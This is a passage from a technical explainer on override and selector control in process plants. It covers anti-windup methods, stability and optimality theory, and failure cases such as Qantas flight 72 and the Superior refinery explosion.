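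Shinskey traces the idea to 1929, when "Doc" Mason of the Foxboro Company replaced the spring that set a pneumatic controller's bias with a bellows fed from the controller's own output. A restriction in the air line slowed the feedback enough to keep the controller stable. *Under the hood of override control* (Wade, 2005) describes how engineers used this design in override schemes by connecting the selector's output to the bellows of both controllers.

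R. Russell Rhinehart gives an example in *Ensuring the right controller is in charge*, a column in the trade magazine Control. A furnace's tubes must stay below 600°F. If the override controller has wound up, the tubes reach 618°F before it takes over. With external reset feedback, the override's bias has settled at the selected command of 62%. Its own command is then 63% when the tubes are just below the limit and 61% just above it, so the low-select switches to the override at the limit.

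For the tank illustration, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bias when the level reaches 30%, 20% or the takeover point | Level at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 120% at a level of 30%, 130% at 20% | 1.7% |
| Bias capped at 100% | 100% at both levels | 7.6% |
| Back-calculation, T_t = 50 s | 50% at a level of 30%, 53% at takeover | 23.6% |
| Back-calculation, T_t = 100 s | 60% throughout | 20% |
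| Integral tracking | 60% throughout | 20% |
| External reset feedback | 60% throughout | 20% |

The last three rows agree only because the pump speed is steady. If the flow controller had raised the speed from 60 to 80% a hundred seconds ago, external reset feedback would have moved the level controller's bias only 63% of the way, to 72.6%. The override would then take over at a level of 23.7%, before the limit, which is useful because a faster pump empties the tank sooner. If the speed had instead dropped from 80 to 60%, the override would take over late, at 16.3%, though the slower pump would give it more time.

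Siemens' *Configuration of Override Control* (2023) describes another method, a limit that moves with the selected command. In its high-select scheme, no controller's command can fall more than 2% below the selected one. An idle controller's command therefore only has to rise slightly for it to take over, though a small disturbance may make it do so early, as with a short tracking time. Siemens also offers a controller block with external reset, which doesn't need the limit.

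### A pump speed that collapses in five scans

Integral tracking can fail badly when two controllers call for a lower speed at the same time. *The pitfalls and promise of override strategies*, by Peter Morgan and Greg McMillan in *Control* magazine, demonstrates this with a pump, a tank and a low-select. Both controllers can call for less speed if a disturbance pushes the flow above its setpoint while the level is below its limit.

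In the simulation, controller A had a gain of 2 and an integral time of 10 seconds, and controller B had a gain of 5 and an integral time of 100 seconds. Both were digital controllers that calculated their commands in repeated scans, one per second. Morgan and McMillan held the errors constant at values that made each controller's proportional term −10%.

Suppose controller A is selected. On the next scan, controller B takes the selected command as its bias, and its proportional term puts its own command 10 points lower, so the low-select switches to B. One scan later, A takes B's command as its bias, and A's proportional term subtracts another 10 points. The table applies their settings to an assumed starting speed of 50%.

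| Scan | Controller A's command (%) | Controller B's command (%) | Selected command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 (A) |
| 1 | 49 | 40 | 40 (B) |
| 2 | 30 | 39.9 | 30 (A) |
| 3 | 29 | 20 | 20 (B) |
| 4 | 10 | 19.9 | 10 (A) |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 (B) |

In Morgan and McMillan's simulation, the command reached its lower limit in five one-second scans. With the same error, controller A alone would have lowered the speed by 5 points in that time. The command falls this fast because each controller subtracts its full proportional correction from a command that already includes the other's. A faster scan makes the problem worse, and on some industrial computers the command could reach its limit in less than a second.

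The usual fix is a first-order filter on the tracking signal, so that an idle controller's bias moves only part of the way toward the selected command in each scan. With a filter time constant of 10 seconds and one-second scans, the bias moves about a tenth of the way. In *Best practices for override control*, an interview in Control (2020), Morgan recommends matching the filter's time constant to the shortest integral time among the controllers. McMillan and Vegas, in *Use External-Reset Feedback for Cascade Control and Slow Final Control Elements*, recommend giving each controller its own filter, set to its own integral time. This seems better if the control system allows it, because an idle controller's bias then follows the same equation as in external reset feedback.

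With a shared filter, the selected command can still jump. In a second case from Morgan and McMillan, the proportional terms are −2% for A and −10% for B. B is selected at first, and A's command gradually drops just below B's. When the low-select switches to A, B becomes idle and starts tracking the filter. The filter's output is 2 points above A's command, so B's −10% term puts B's command 8 points below A's. The low-select then switches back to B, and the pump's command drops by 8 points in a single scan.

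Morgan and McMillan then let the flow and level respond to the pump. The inflow was 50% and the flow setpoint 60%, so the tank drained until the level override took over at about 120 seconds. At 140 seconds they added a disturbance that increased the flow. About six seconds later, the flow controller's command fell below the level controller's for one scan, and the pump speed command jumped when the level controller took over again. Without the filter, it jumped several times in a row. With external reset feedback, it didn't jump, even though the disturbance was slightly larger.

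External reset feedback avoids the jump because a controller's bias is always the output of the same lag, whether the controller is selected or idle. Under integral tracking, the bias comes from the controller's own integration while it is selected and from the tracking signal while it is idle, and the two values can differ at the moment of switching. With external reset feedback, the level override also took over at a higher tank level in their simulation, and the level undershot its limit by less. The override's bias lagged behind the rising pump speed by its own long integral time, whereas the shared filter followed the speed closely.

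Wade found a similar fault when simulating a slow loop and a fast one with unfiltered integral tracking, which Wade calls forced initialization. After a sudden disturbance, the fast override took over and quickly cut the valve opening. As the override's command rose again, it passed the slow controller's command for a single scan. The tracking logic then reset the override's command to the slow controller's command plus a correction that was still negative, so the valve closed further. The valve ended up much less open than either variable required, and the slow loop took a long time to recover.

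Some systems use output tracking, which sets the idle controller's whole command, not just its bias, equal to the selected one. Wade shows that this can act like a ratchet. The two commands are equal after each scan, so a low-select effectively chooses the smaller of the two controllers' next changes. If a brief disturbance makes the fast override close the valve by 5 points, the low-select passes that change. When the disturbance ends, the override calls for an increase, but the slow controller is still at its setpoint and calls for no change. The low-select chooses no change over the increase, so the valve stays 5 points too far closed until the slow variable drifts off its setpoint.

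Most of this evidence comes from simulations built to expose the faults, and Morgan and McMillan admit that their conditions may seem contrived. But McMillan met the problem in real control systems of the 1980s, where correctly configured override controllers could "walk off" to an output limit while idle. Wade considers the methods about equally good when the loops respond at similar speeds. However, an override often protects a fast variable, such as a pressure, while the primary controller regulates a slow one, so the speeds may not be similar where it matters most. External reset feedback is the safest default for such schemes, although not every vendor supports it.

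### Feeding back what the pump actually does

The selected command is the right feedback signal only if the pump or valve follows it promptly. If the equipment responds slowly, even the selected controller can wind up, because its integral term keeps accumulating error while the equipment catches up. Shinskey describes this fault at a nuclear power plant whose feedwater pumps controlled the water level in the reactor. Engineers had given the flow controller an integral time of 0.18 minutes, based on how fast they expected the pumps to change speed. With one pump running, control was acceptable until a disturbance set off a growing oscillation. The pump was much slower than expected, and stabilizing the loop required an integral time of 1.6 minutes.

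Shinskey solves this by feeding back the measured pump speed instead of the command, so that the controller integrates only as fast as the pump can respond. When the selector's output is a setpoint for a second controller, that controller's measured variable should also go back to all the controllers ahead of the selector. McMillan and Vegas warn that the measurement must update at least twice as often as the PID controller runs. Any other primary controller that accumulates past errors, including a learned policy, would need similar feedback.

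### Manual control and the order of calculation

Operators sometimes need to set the pump speed by hand. Bumpless transfer means the speed doesn't jump when they switch a controller to manual or back to automatic. In an ordinary loop, switching to manual doesn't cause a jump because the pump is already receiving the controller's last command. But in an override scheme, the flow controller's command may be 70% while the level override is holding the pump at 40%. If the operator switches the flow controller to manual then, its command stays at 70%, and the pump may speed up to that value as the tank refills.

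Morgan's remedy is to put the flow controller in output tracking for one scan as it goes to manual. This sets its command to 40%, so the operator starts from the pump's actual speed, and the controller then behaves like any other in manual. Output tracking is safe here because it lasts only one scan. For the switch back to automatic, Skogestad adjusts the constant u₀ so that the calculated command equals the manual one.

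The override controller should stay locked in automatic. In manual, it would send the selector a fixed value regardless of the tank level. Morgan also worries that an operator in an emergency might try to move the valve through the override controller by mistake. With the lock in place, operators can take manual control only through the flow controller, and the level override still protects the tank while they do.

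A digital system runs its blocks one after another, so their order matters. If the flow controller runs before the logic that determines which controller is selected, it uses the previous scan's selection and may start from the wrong bias. Morgan recommends keeping all the override logic in one module and calculating the tracking signals before the PID blocks run. Siemens advises running both controllers and the selector in one task, at a rate suited to the faster loop.

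### A batch reactor with 12 override controllers

Another way to avoid windup is to leave out the integral term. McMillan did this on a batch reactor that was making a sold-out product at twice its design capacity. The reaction gave off heat and gas. The liquid swelled, gas burst into the condenser above the reactor, and the cooling and venting systems were past their limits, especially in hot weather or when several reactors peaked together. McMillan and Weiner report in *Loops are Not Just for Continuous Processes* that any one of a dozen conditions, such as high pressure or a hot condenser, made the protective interlocks shut off the feeds. This happened in nearly every batch, and restarting caused the operators a lot of trouble.

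McMillan gave each of the 12 conditions its own override controller and sent their commands to a low-select, which set the highest feed rate that all of them allowed. The controllers had only proportional and derivative terms, so the point at which each took over moved with the load, as it did with the tank's proportional override. McMillan included the derivative term because the reaction could heat itself up.

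The operators' display showed the feed rate that each controller would allow and how long each had been selected. Patterns in these records helped the operators recognize trouble with the cooling or vents and changes in the raw materials. Only four of the controllers ever took over, and the other eight were unnecessary because holding the first four variables at their limits kept the rest away from theirs. McMillan and Weiner still recommend starting with all the candidates, since nobody could have known beforehand which four would matter.

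The trips stopped, and each batch took less time. McMillan put the reduction at 40% in the 2020 interview, but at "over 25%" in the earlier column with Weiner. Both figures are one engineer's recollections of the same project, so the lower one is safer to quote. A large gain is plausible, because the old system stopped the feeds completely at each limit, while the overrides only slowed them.

### Commissioning checklist

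- Tune each controller with the selector bypassed, as Rhinehart advises, so that its command reaches the process. Keep the trip system in service.
- Confirm that every controller with an integral term receives the selected command, or the measured response of the pump or valve, as its feedback signal.
- If the system uses integral tracking, check that each tracking signal has a filter.
- Move the override setpoint toward the current measurement until the override takes over, and record the value at which it does. Then move the setpoint back and check that the primary controller returns promptly.
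- In simulation, make two controllers call for a lower command at the same time (or a higher one, for a high-select) and look for jumps in the selected command.
- Switch the primary controller to manual and back while the override is active.
- Check that operators can't put the override in manual, and that their display shows which controller is selected.
- Set an alarm beyond the override setpoint. Siemens points out that such an alarm appears only if the override has failed.

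## When is selector control stable, and when is it the best possible control?

A control loop is stable if disturbances die out. Engineers usually tune each controller in an override scheme separately, so they know that each loop is stable when it alone controls the pump or valve. But a disturbance can make the selector switch back and forth between controllers. Montazeri-Gh and Imani (2020), in *Stability analysis of override logic system containing state feedback regulators*, warn that the whole system may be unstable even if each loop is stable.

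### Two stable loops with an unstable selector

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let y be a variable's deviation from its setpoint and u the command. The process tends to swing back and forth:

next y = u − 0.8 · (previous y)

Controller A commands 0.6 times the current deviation, controller B commands −1.2 times the deviation, and both commands go to a low-select. The table shows the deviation at every fourth step for starting values of 8 and −10.

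| Step | Controller A alone | Controller B alone | Low-select of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12.4 | 5.6 | −12.4 |
| 6 | −4.8 | −2.6 | −14.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.0 | −16.6 |
| 14 | 2.9 | −0.2 | −19.1 |

Either controller alone makes the swings die out, but with the low-select they grow by about 16% every four steps. Alone, each controller pushes the process up during one part of the swing and down during the other. The low-select passes B's command when the deviation is positive and A's when the deviation is negative. Both commands are negative, so the process gets only downward pushes, which on balance enlarge the swing.

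### A stability test for two loops

To analyse a selector, control theorists rewrite it as one controller plus a correction:

min(u₁, u₂) = u₁ − max(0, u₁ − u₂)

The correction is zero while controller 1 is selected and equals the full difference between the two commands while controller 2 is selected. The circle criterion, a stability theorem, covers loops that contain this kind of correction. For two linear loops, it implies that the combination is stable if each loop is stable alone and the angle between the complex numbers 1 + L₁ and 1 + L₂ stays safely below 90° at every frequency. L₁ and L₂ describe how an oscillation at a given frequency changes in size and timing on one trip around each loop.

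In the example, the growing swing repeats every four steps, and the angle at that period is about 152°. The test is conservative, so a scheme that fails it may still be stable. L has to include any anti-windup feedback, because that feedback is part of the loops.

A. M. Foss studied the stability of a selector scheme on a linear gas turbine model in 1981. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger began publishing on single-loop override control of linear plants in 1983, and Schulze and Richter consider their work the most comprehensive in *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (2023). Montazeri-Gh and Imani developed a test for jet engines whose controllers use the engine's full state, meaning all the variables that determine its future behaviour. *Stability Analysis of a Multi-loop Controller Containing Output Feedback Regulators* (Imani, 2022) covers controllers that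 use only measured outputs, with a limit on the fuel flow.

These methods let an engineer check a particular design, but they give no general assurance. The textbook chapter *Engine Limit Management with Sliding Modes* noted that, even for linear controllers, no published theory fully described which one would be active once the engine settled. The check can also be laborious. *SMT-based stability verification* (2023), which studies a switching controller and an engine model with 18 state variables, points out that numerical proofs are prone to calculation errors, while exact symbolic methods typically can't handle problems of industrial size.

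### A compressor with two adjustable devices

Schulze and Richter analysed a nonlinear model of an industrial centrifugal compressor. Too little gas flow through the compressor causes surge, an instability that can make the machine vibrate violently or destroy it. The control system can adjust the guide vanes, which regulate the compressor, and a blow-off valve, which vents compressed gas to keep the flow up. A main controller holds the discharge pressure, while limit controllers guard against surge and excessive pressure.

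The command to the guide vanes is

guide vanes = max{ min[ max(p₁, p₂), p₃, p₄ ], min[ max(p₅, p₆), p₇, p₈ ] }

Commands p₁ to p₃ make the discharge pressure follow a ramp between two values, and p₅ to p₇ do the same for the surge limit. Command p₄ enforces the maximum pressure when the blow-off valve is closed, and p₈ enforces it when the valve is open. The valve has a similar chain of selectors.

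Schulze and Richter require the difference between two controllers' commands to be a continuous function of the compressor's state. Control then passes from one controller to the other on a surface where their commands are equal, so the command doesn't jump when the state crosses that surface.

This condition rules out sliding. If the command jumped at the boundary, each controller might drive the compressor back into the other's region, and the system would then switch endlessly while moving along the boundary. In a real machine, this would appear as chattering, which is rapid switching between controllers.

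The proof of stability needs three further conditions:

- Each controller, acting alone, brings the compressor to its own steady state from anywhere nearby.
- The steady states of successive controllers are close enough together that a switch never leaves the compressor outside the new controller's range.
- Each controller stays selected long enough for the compressor to settle before the next switch. This minimum is the dwell time.

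For example, suppose every controller works within 5 units of its steady state and the steady states are at most 3 units apart. The compressor must then be within 2 units of the current steady state before each switch. If the error shrinks with a time constant of 10 seconds, it takes about 9 seconds to fall from 5 units to 2, so switches must be at least that far apart.

Schulze and Richter call the result practical stability. The compressor stays within a known distance of its current target, but it can't stay arbitrarily close because the target moves at every switch. Nothing in the selector enforces the dwell time, so the proof has to assume that switching is slow. Schulze and Richter add that fast switching is a well-known cause of instability in industrial compressors.

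They tested the scheme in two simulations. In both, the target for the pressure ratio (discharge pressure divided by inlet pressure) rose from 1.7 to 2.0. In one, the maximum allowed ratio was 1.9. The pressure limiter took over as the ratio rose and held it at 1.9 while downstream demand varied. It used only the guide vanes, which saves energy compared with the common practice of venting compressed gas to limit the pressure. In the other, the maximum was 2.05, too high for the ratio to reach, and a downstream valve closed much further than in the first simulation. The surge controllers took over, opened the blow-off valve and held the compressor at the surge control line, the boundary it must not cross.

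In both simulations, the compressor had nearly settled before each switch, as the proof requires. But one run had only two switches and the other three, so they hardly tested the assumption about dwell time. Schulze and Richter leave trials on a real compressor and tests with an inaccurate model to future work.

### Noise, chattering and the missing theory

Real measurements are noisy, so two commands that are close together can cross many times a second. Skogestad writes in the 2026 paper that noise can cause chattering for certain parameter values. He adds that many theoretical questions about the dynamics and stability of switching schemes remain open, and that rules are lacking for more general cases with many constraints.

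If the controllers are simple functions of the measurements, a low-select turns this noise into a small bias. For example, if two commands both average 60%, with independent noise of one percentage point, the selected command averages about 59.4%. The problem is worse if each switch also changes a controller's integral term, as with the pump whose speed collapsed in five scans.

One remedy is a dead-band, which lets a new controller take over only when its command is beyond the selected one by some margin. Another is to enforce a dwell time. In an override scheme, however, a dead-band makes the command jump by its width at each switch, which breaks the continuity condition that ruled out sliding in the compressor. A dwell time may keep the primary controller in charge while the process crosses a limit. Skogestad considers both usually unnecessary with good anti-windup.

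Skogestad's evidence comes from more than 60 years of industrial use and from simulations such as the one of the barn. In that simulation, delaying both measurements by one minute made almost no difference, and a three-minute delay caused only minor oscillations, although the barn's time constants are about six minutes. This is good evidence that well-designed schemes usually behave well, but weaker evidence about an unusual primary controller, because the industrial record consists mostly of PID loops and operators' settings.

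### When riding a limit is optimal

A selector scheme can be stable and still waste production or energy. At steady state, the middle-value rule gives the best input for a single pump or valve. Optimizing over time is harder because the controller's current input affects which inputs the limits will allow later.

Taghavian, Drummond and Johansson (2023), in *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?*, studied problems with one input, where more input is always better until an output reaches its limit. In these problems, which they call monotone, raising the input never lowers the state or the reward, and it raises every output that has a limit. When charging a battery, for example, more current adds more charge but also raises the voltage.

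The obvious policy is to use as much input as the limits allow at every moment. Control theorists call it bang-ride, because the input is either at its own maximum (the "bang") or at the value that keeps some other variable at its limit (the "ride"). For each limit i, let Kᵢ(x) be the input that would put the limited output exactly at its limit when the process is in state x. With K₀ as the maximum input, the policy is

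u = min{ K₀, K₁(x), K₂(x), … }

This is a low-select. Each Kᵢ acts as an override controller, but calculates its command from an exact model and the full state.

Taghavian and colleagues proved three theorems about when no other policy can do better:

- **Nonlinear systems:** The policy is optimal if raising the state never raises any of the limited outputs. Pushing hard now then never leaves less room later.
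- **Linear systems, exact condition:** For a linear process and reward, they give a formula that holds if and only if the policy is optimal. In economic terms, no limit that the policy rides may have a negative shadow price at any step, because a negative price would mean that staying below the limit at that step pays. Checking this takes a full model.
- **Linear systems, simple test:** The policy is always optimal if a brief pulse of input affects the limited outputs most strongly at once and less and less afterwards. An engineer can check this without a model by making a step change in the input and seeing whether the outputs rise ever more slowly.

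### A counterexample in two steps

Taghavian and colleagues also show that the policy can fail over just two steps. The reward is the sum of the two inputs. Each input may be at most u_max, and one limited output depends on both:

first output = D · u₀

second output = D · u₁ + c · u₀

The output may not exceed D · u_max. The bang-ride policy uses u_max at the first step. The limit allows only γ · u_max at the second step, where γ = (D − c)/D, so the total is (1 + γ) · u_max. Waiting at the first step and using u_max at the second gives a total of u_max, which is better if γ is negative.

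The table uses u_max = 10 and D = 1.

| Delayed effect, c | γ | Bang-ride inputs | Bang-ride total | Total from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, then 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, then −5 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, most of the first input's effect on the output arrives a step late, so the policy has to follow it with a negative input half as large to keep the output within its limit. If the input couldn't go below zero, as with a heater that can't cool, the output would reach 15 and break its limit of 10 whatever the controller did next. A controller can therefore respect every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

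### Charging a battery

The usual way to charge a lithium-ion battery is to apply the maximum current until the voltage reaches its limit and then reduce the current to hold the voltage there. This is a bang-ride policy. Taghavian and colleagues tested whether it is optimal in two kinds of battery model.

One kind of battery model describes how lithium spreads through the electrodes, and the charger must keep the lithium concentration at the electrode surface below a limit. With published parameters for three batteries of different chemistry, the effect of a current pulse on that concentration faded steadily, so the linear test proves that the bang-ride policy is optimal for all three.

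The other kind represents the battery as an electrical circuit. The limits were 100 amperes for the current and 0.2 volts for the overpotential, the extra voltage caused by charging. The policy is optimal here too, provided the controller updates often enough. The test allowed up to 327 seconds between updates, and the simulation used 0.05 seconds.

They then replaced the exact formula with an ordinary selector scheme, in which a PID controller held the overpotential and a low-select capped the current. This scheme needed neither a model nor the full state, and it performed almost as well as the optimal policy. The main difference came after 421 seconds, when the voltage limit took over from the current limit. The overpotential then went slightly over its limit, and the overshoot was considerably larger with gains from a commercial automatic tuner. They write that it is not known in general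 whether any PID gains and anti-windup method can guarantee that the limit always holds. The theorems are therefore about an ideal selector scheme, and a real one also needs some back-off from the limit.

Shi, Sass and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Bang-Ride Optimal Control* for systems that change continuously. For linear monotone systems, they found that the largest allowed input is a good candidate for the optimum when the limited variable is not too sensitive to the state relative to its sensitivity to the input. Their conditions are necessary for a policy to be optimal, but meeting them doesn't prove that it is.

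They also show why a simple rule is attractive. According to an estimate they cite, using gradient descent to optimize battery charging in a detailed electrochemical model would take one desktop processor between 6 and 80 years. A rule that keeps the charging at its limits needs only one simulation, but in some settings its result is not optimal.

### Selectors and model predictive control

Model predictive control could have solved the two-step problem, because it calculates the effects of today's input on tomorrow's limits.

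| | Selectors and PID controllers | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the design | The direction of each effect, a tuned loop for each limit and a choice of which input serves it | A dynamic model of the process |
| Needed while running | Measurements of the limited variables | Measurements, an estimate of the state and repeated optimization |
| Several inputs | Each limit normally has one input | Coordinates all the inputs |
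| Limits ahead | Acts when the commands cross | Can act before the process reaches the limit |
| Conflicting limits | Follow a fixed ranking | Can follow a ranking or a weighted compromise |

If operators know that a tank's inflow will stop in an hour, a predictive controller can slow the pump now, while a level override waits until the level has fallen. But a predictive controller depends on an accurate model, and its optimization takes time. Bernardino and Skogestad (2024), in *Decentralized control using selectors for optimal steady-state operation with changing active constraints*, argue that simple loops can sometimes earn more than a predictive controller that optimizes the plant's economics, because engineers can tune them to react faster to disturbances.

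Bernardino and Skogestad also worked out when selectors can find the steady-state optimum of a plant with several inputs. Their main condition is that the plant has at least as many inputs as limits and that the limits respond to the inputs in independent ways. Each limit is then paired with its own input, and a selector chooses between two controllers for that input. One holds the limit, and the other minimizes the plant's cost in a direction that doesn't disturb the other limits.

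With four limits and five inputs, there are up to 16 combinations of active limits. A separate set of controllers for each would require 80 controllers, whereas this scheme uses nine. But those nine have to work in all 16 combinations, even though the loops affect one another differently in each. As in a plant with one input, the direction of each input's effect on the variable it keeps within a limit must stay the same when other limits become active. Bernardino and Skogestad offer an alternative in which one controller sets the target for another. This removes the condition on direction but requires slower outer loops.

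The scheme was tested on a simulation of the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem. It adjusted the feed rate of one reactant and the temperature, with limits on the amounts of a by-product and of unreacted feed. The reactor settled at the optimum when neither limit was active and when both were. When only one was active, it lost some money relative to the optimum, because the scheme used cost directions calculated at a single operating point. At one set of feed and price conditions, the scheme kept the reactor at one limit when it should have kept it at both. Both amounts stayed within their limits except for brief overshoots.

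The scheme also needs a continuous estimate of how the cost changes with each input, which in the simulations came from a perfect model of the reactor. Selectors can enforce limits without a model, but finding the best operating point between the limits may still require one. If a plant has more limits than inputs, as the barn does, the general result doesn't apply unless the extra limits fall into groups that respond to the inputs in the same way.

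### Jet engines and the limit that was not near

US rules require a commercial jet engine to go from 15% to 95% of its thrust within five seconds, which leaves little time for unnecessary overrides. *Engine Limit Management with Sliding Modes* notes that limit controllers can take over even when their variables are far from the limits, which slows the engine's response.

This happens because the selector compares commands, not distances from limits. Suppose a temperature controller allows fuel flow to rise by 0.2% per second for every degree below the limit. At 100 degrees below the limit, it allows 20% per second. If the pilot pushes the throttle forward and the primary controller commands 30% per second, the low-select passes only 20%, although the engine is far below its temperature limit.

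*Reducing Conservatism in Aircraft Engine Response Using Conditionally Active Min-Max Limit Regulators*, by May and Garg at NASA, keeps the selectors but makes each limit controller active only near its limit. NASA's patent, *Conditionally active min-max limit regulators*, also requires the variable to be changing fast enough to reach the limit soon. In the example, the temperature controller would stay out of the comparison at 100 degrees below the limit, and the engine would get the 30%. Tech Briefs' *Conditionally Active Min-Max Limit Regulators* reports that thrust responded faster while the engine stayed within all its safety limits. However, the fuel command can jump when a limit controller becomes active, so the continuity argument used for the compressor no longer applies.

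*Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control*, by Schierman, Neal and colleagues, traces the slow response in a NASA engine simulation to one poorly tuned limit controller. An automatic tuning procedure improved the response without any change to the selectors. In the example, doubling the temperature controller's gain would let it allow 40% per second at the same distance, so it would no longer interfere. The result shows that a min-max scheme doesn't have to be over-cautious, though one simulated engine can't show that tuning is always enough. A higher gain also leaves less time to slow the engine down as it approaches the limit.

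The same selectors can also be too permissive. *A Min-Max selector controller for turbofan engines with improvement of limit management* warns that conventional min-max schemes with linear controllers don't guarantee the limits during rapid changes. Even if each limit controller is tuned not to overshoot, a variable that depends on the engine's acceleration can exceed its limit while another controller is in charge. The paper proposes accounting for those limits when designing the other controllers, which loses some of the convenience of tuning each loop separately.

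## How do override schemes fail in real plants?

A stable, well-tuned override can still fail to protect the plant. A sensor must measure the limited variable, a controller must turn the reading into a command, the selector must pass that command, the valve or pump must carry it out, and the process must respond in the expected direction and in time. The table sorts failures by the step that goes wrong.

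| What breaks | What the operator sees | Main guard |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is wrong | An unexplained slowdown, or nothing | Several sensors, with an alarm when they disagree |
| Nobody measures the limit | Nothing until the damage is done | A direct measurement for each limit in each operating mode |
| The input's effect changes sign | The override is active, but the variable moves further past its limit | Another limit that keeps the process out of that region |
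| The dead time is longer than the margin allows | The override is active, but the variable overshoots | More back-off, or acting on a predicted value |
| The valve sticks or leaks | The command changes, but the flow doesn't follow | Position or flow feedback, inspection, a second valve |
| The override is in manual or bypassed | Normal running | An alarm, and an expiry time on each bypass |
| The selectors are in the wrong order | Normal running until two limits conflict | Simulated conflicts before startup |
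| Another variable has no controller | One variable steady at its limit, another drifting | A separate limit with its own input |

In several of these cases, the plant looks normal until it needs the override. If it needs the override only once a year, the fault can go unnoticed for a year. Accident reports show how some of these failures develop, but a few accidents aren't enough to estimate how common each failure is.

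### Sensors that fail high and sensors that fail low

In the tank example, the proportional level controller commands a pump speed of four times the measured level, up to 100%, and the flow controller normally commands 60%. Suppose the level transmitter fails and reads 0% while the tank is 60% full. The level controller's command drops to zero, the low-select passes it on, and the pump stops. The plant loses production and the tank may overflow, but the operators soon notice that the flow has stopped.

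If the transmitter instead fails at 100%, the level controller's command stays at 100% and the low-select keeps passing the flow controller's 60%. Nothing visible changes, but the tank has lost its protection. The next time the inflow drops, the pump will run the tank dry while the display shows it full. A level reading stuck at 60% has the same effect and is harder to spot, because 60% is a plausible level.

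A low-select passes on a fault that makes a command too low and masks one that makes it too high. A high-select does the reverse.

Smaller errors follow the same pattern. If the transmitter reads 10 points too high, the override takes over at a true level of 5% instead of 15%. If the inflow is only what the pump moves at 40% speed, the tank will be empty by the time the pump slows to that speed. If the transmitter reads 10 points too low, the override takes over at 25%, which is safe but reduces the plant's usable storage.

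The override protects against faults in the primary controller's sensor. If the flow transmitter fails and reads zero, the flow controller raises its command to 100% and the pump draws down the tank until the level override takes over. If the inflow equals the pump's flow at 60% speed, the level settles at 15%. This protection works only if the two controllers have separate sensors.

More overrides mean more sensors that can fail. On McMillan's batch reactor, a fault in any of 12 measurements could have cut the feed unnecessarily or removed the protection for one limit. Eight of the 12 overrides never took over, so a fault that disabled one of them could have gone unnoticed indefinitely. The operators' display showed the feed rate that each override would allow, which gave them some chance of noticing a rate that never changed.

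A false reading can do more harm when its limit has a high priority. In the barn, the 3000 ppm carbon dioxide limit outranks all the others. If the carbon dioxide sensor falsely read 4000 ppm when it was −10°C outside, the fan would go to full speed. The barn's other figures imply that the indoor temperature would fall from 2.6 to about −3.5°C, even with a working thermometer. A false reading of 2000 ppm would do less harm, because the 0°C controller outranks the 1000 ppm controller and would slow the fan.

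Engineers can set many transmitters to send a chosen extreme value when they detect an internal fault. For the tank, the right choice is a low reading, which slows the pump. But this doesn't help when a reading freezes or drifts and the transmitter's self-checks miss it. Finding those faults takes regular tests or a comparison with other sensors.

### Taking the middle of three readings

Plants often install three sensors for a critical measurement and use the median (middle) reading. Lipták's *Override and selective control* (Control Global, 2017) recommends median selectors or voting systems for critical reactor feeds and for corrosive, dirty, vibrating or hot surroundings. The table compares the median with two alternatives when the tank's true level is about 15%.

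| Condition of the sensors | Readings (%) | Lowest | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 14, 15, 16 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| One fails low | 0, 14, 15 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| One fails high | 14, 15, 100 | 14 | 43 | 15 |
| Two fail high | 14, 100, 100 | 14 | 71 | 100 |

The average is a poor choice because one sensor failing high is enough to keep the level override from taking over. Using the lowest reading preserves the protection even if two sensors fail high, but any one sensor failing low stops the pump. The median tolerates one failure in either direction.

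After one sensor has failed high, however, the median is the higher of the other two readings, so a second high failure removes the protection. The plant therefore needs an alarm for disagreement between the sensors, and technicians need to repair the faulty one promptly. The median also can't correct an error that all three sensors share, such as a calibration mistake or a blockage in a common pipe, and the alarm won't sound because the readings agree.

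### An airliner that acted on false data

The logic that compares sensors can also be at fault, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *In-flight upset* (2011), its report on an accident on Qantas flight 72. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three units supplying its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

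On 7 October 2008, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The computers held a stored value for 1.2 seconds, and their logic couldn't handle spikes that same interval apart. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

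A plain median would have ignored the spikes, because the other two units were working normally. Airbus's interim fix instead kept the average of units 1 and 2, removed the 1.2-second memory and added checks on whether the three sensors agreed, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

The ATSB judged the original logic generally very effective, and this was the only known accident of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. But design reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw. The accident is evidence about voting logic rather than selectors, though an override that gets its measurement from faulty voting logic will act on the same false data.

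### An override with nothing left to close

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated explosions at refineries in Torrance, California, in 2015 and Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018. Both began in a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. A hot powdered catalyst circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns carbon deposits off it. Slide valves control this flow. The unit can explode if the air mixes with hydrocarbon vapour.

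The Superior refinery had an override to guard against this, according to the CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022). It monitored the pressure drop across each slide valve, because gas and catalyst could flow backwards if the drop became negative. In normal operation, the drop across the valve below the reactor was about 6 pounds per square inch (psi). Alarms sounded at about 3.3 and 2.8 psi. At 2 psi the override began to close both valves, and at zero it closed them completely.

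On 26 April 2018, operators were shutting the unit down for maintenance. They closed both valves early in the procedure, so the override had nothing left to close. Air from the regenerator leaked through the valve below the reactor, then passed through the reactor and the main distillation column into vessels that contained flammable gas. About four hours after the operators stopped the oil feed, two of the vessels exploded. The explosion and the fire that followed injured 36 people and caused about $550 million in damage.

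The refinery's 2016 risk study had identified 39 ways the flow could reverse, and for most of them it listed the override as the only independent safeguard. But none of the 39 involved a startup or shutdown.

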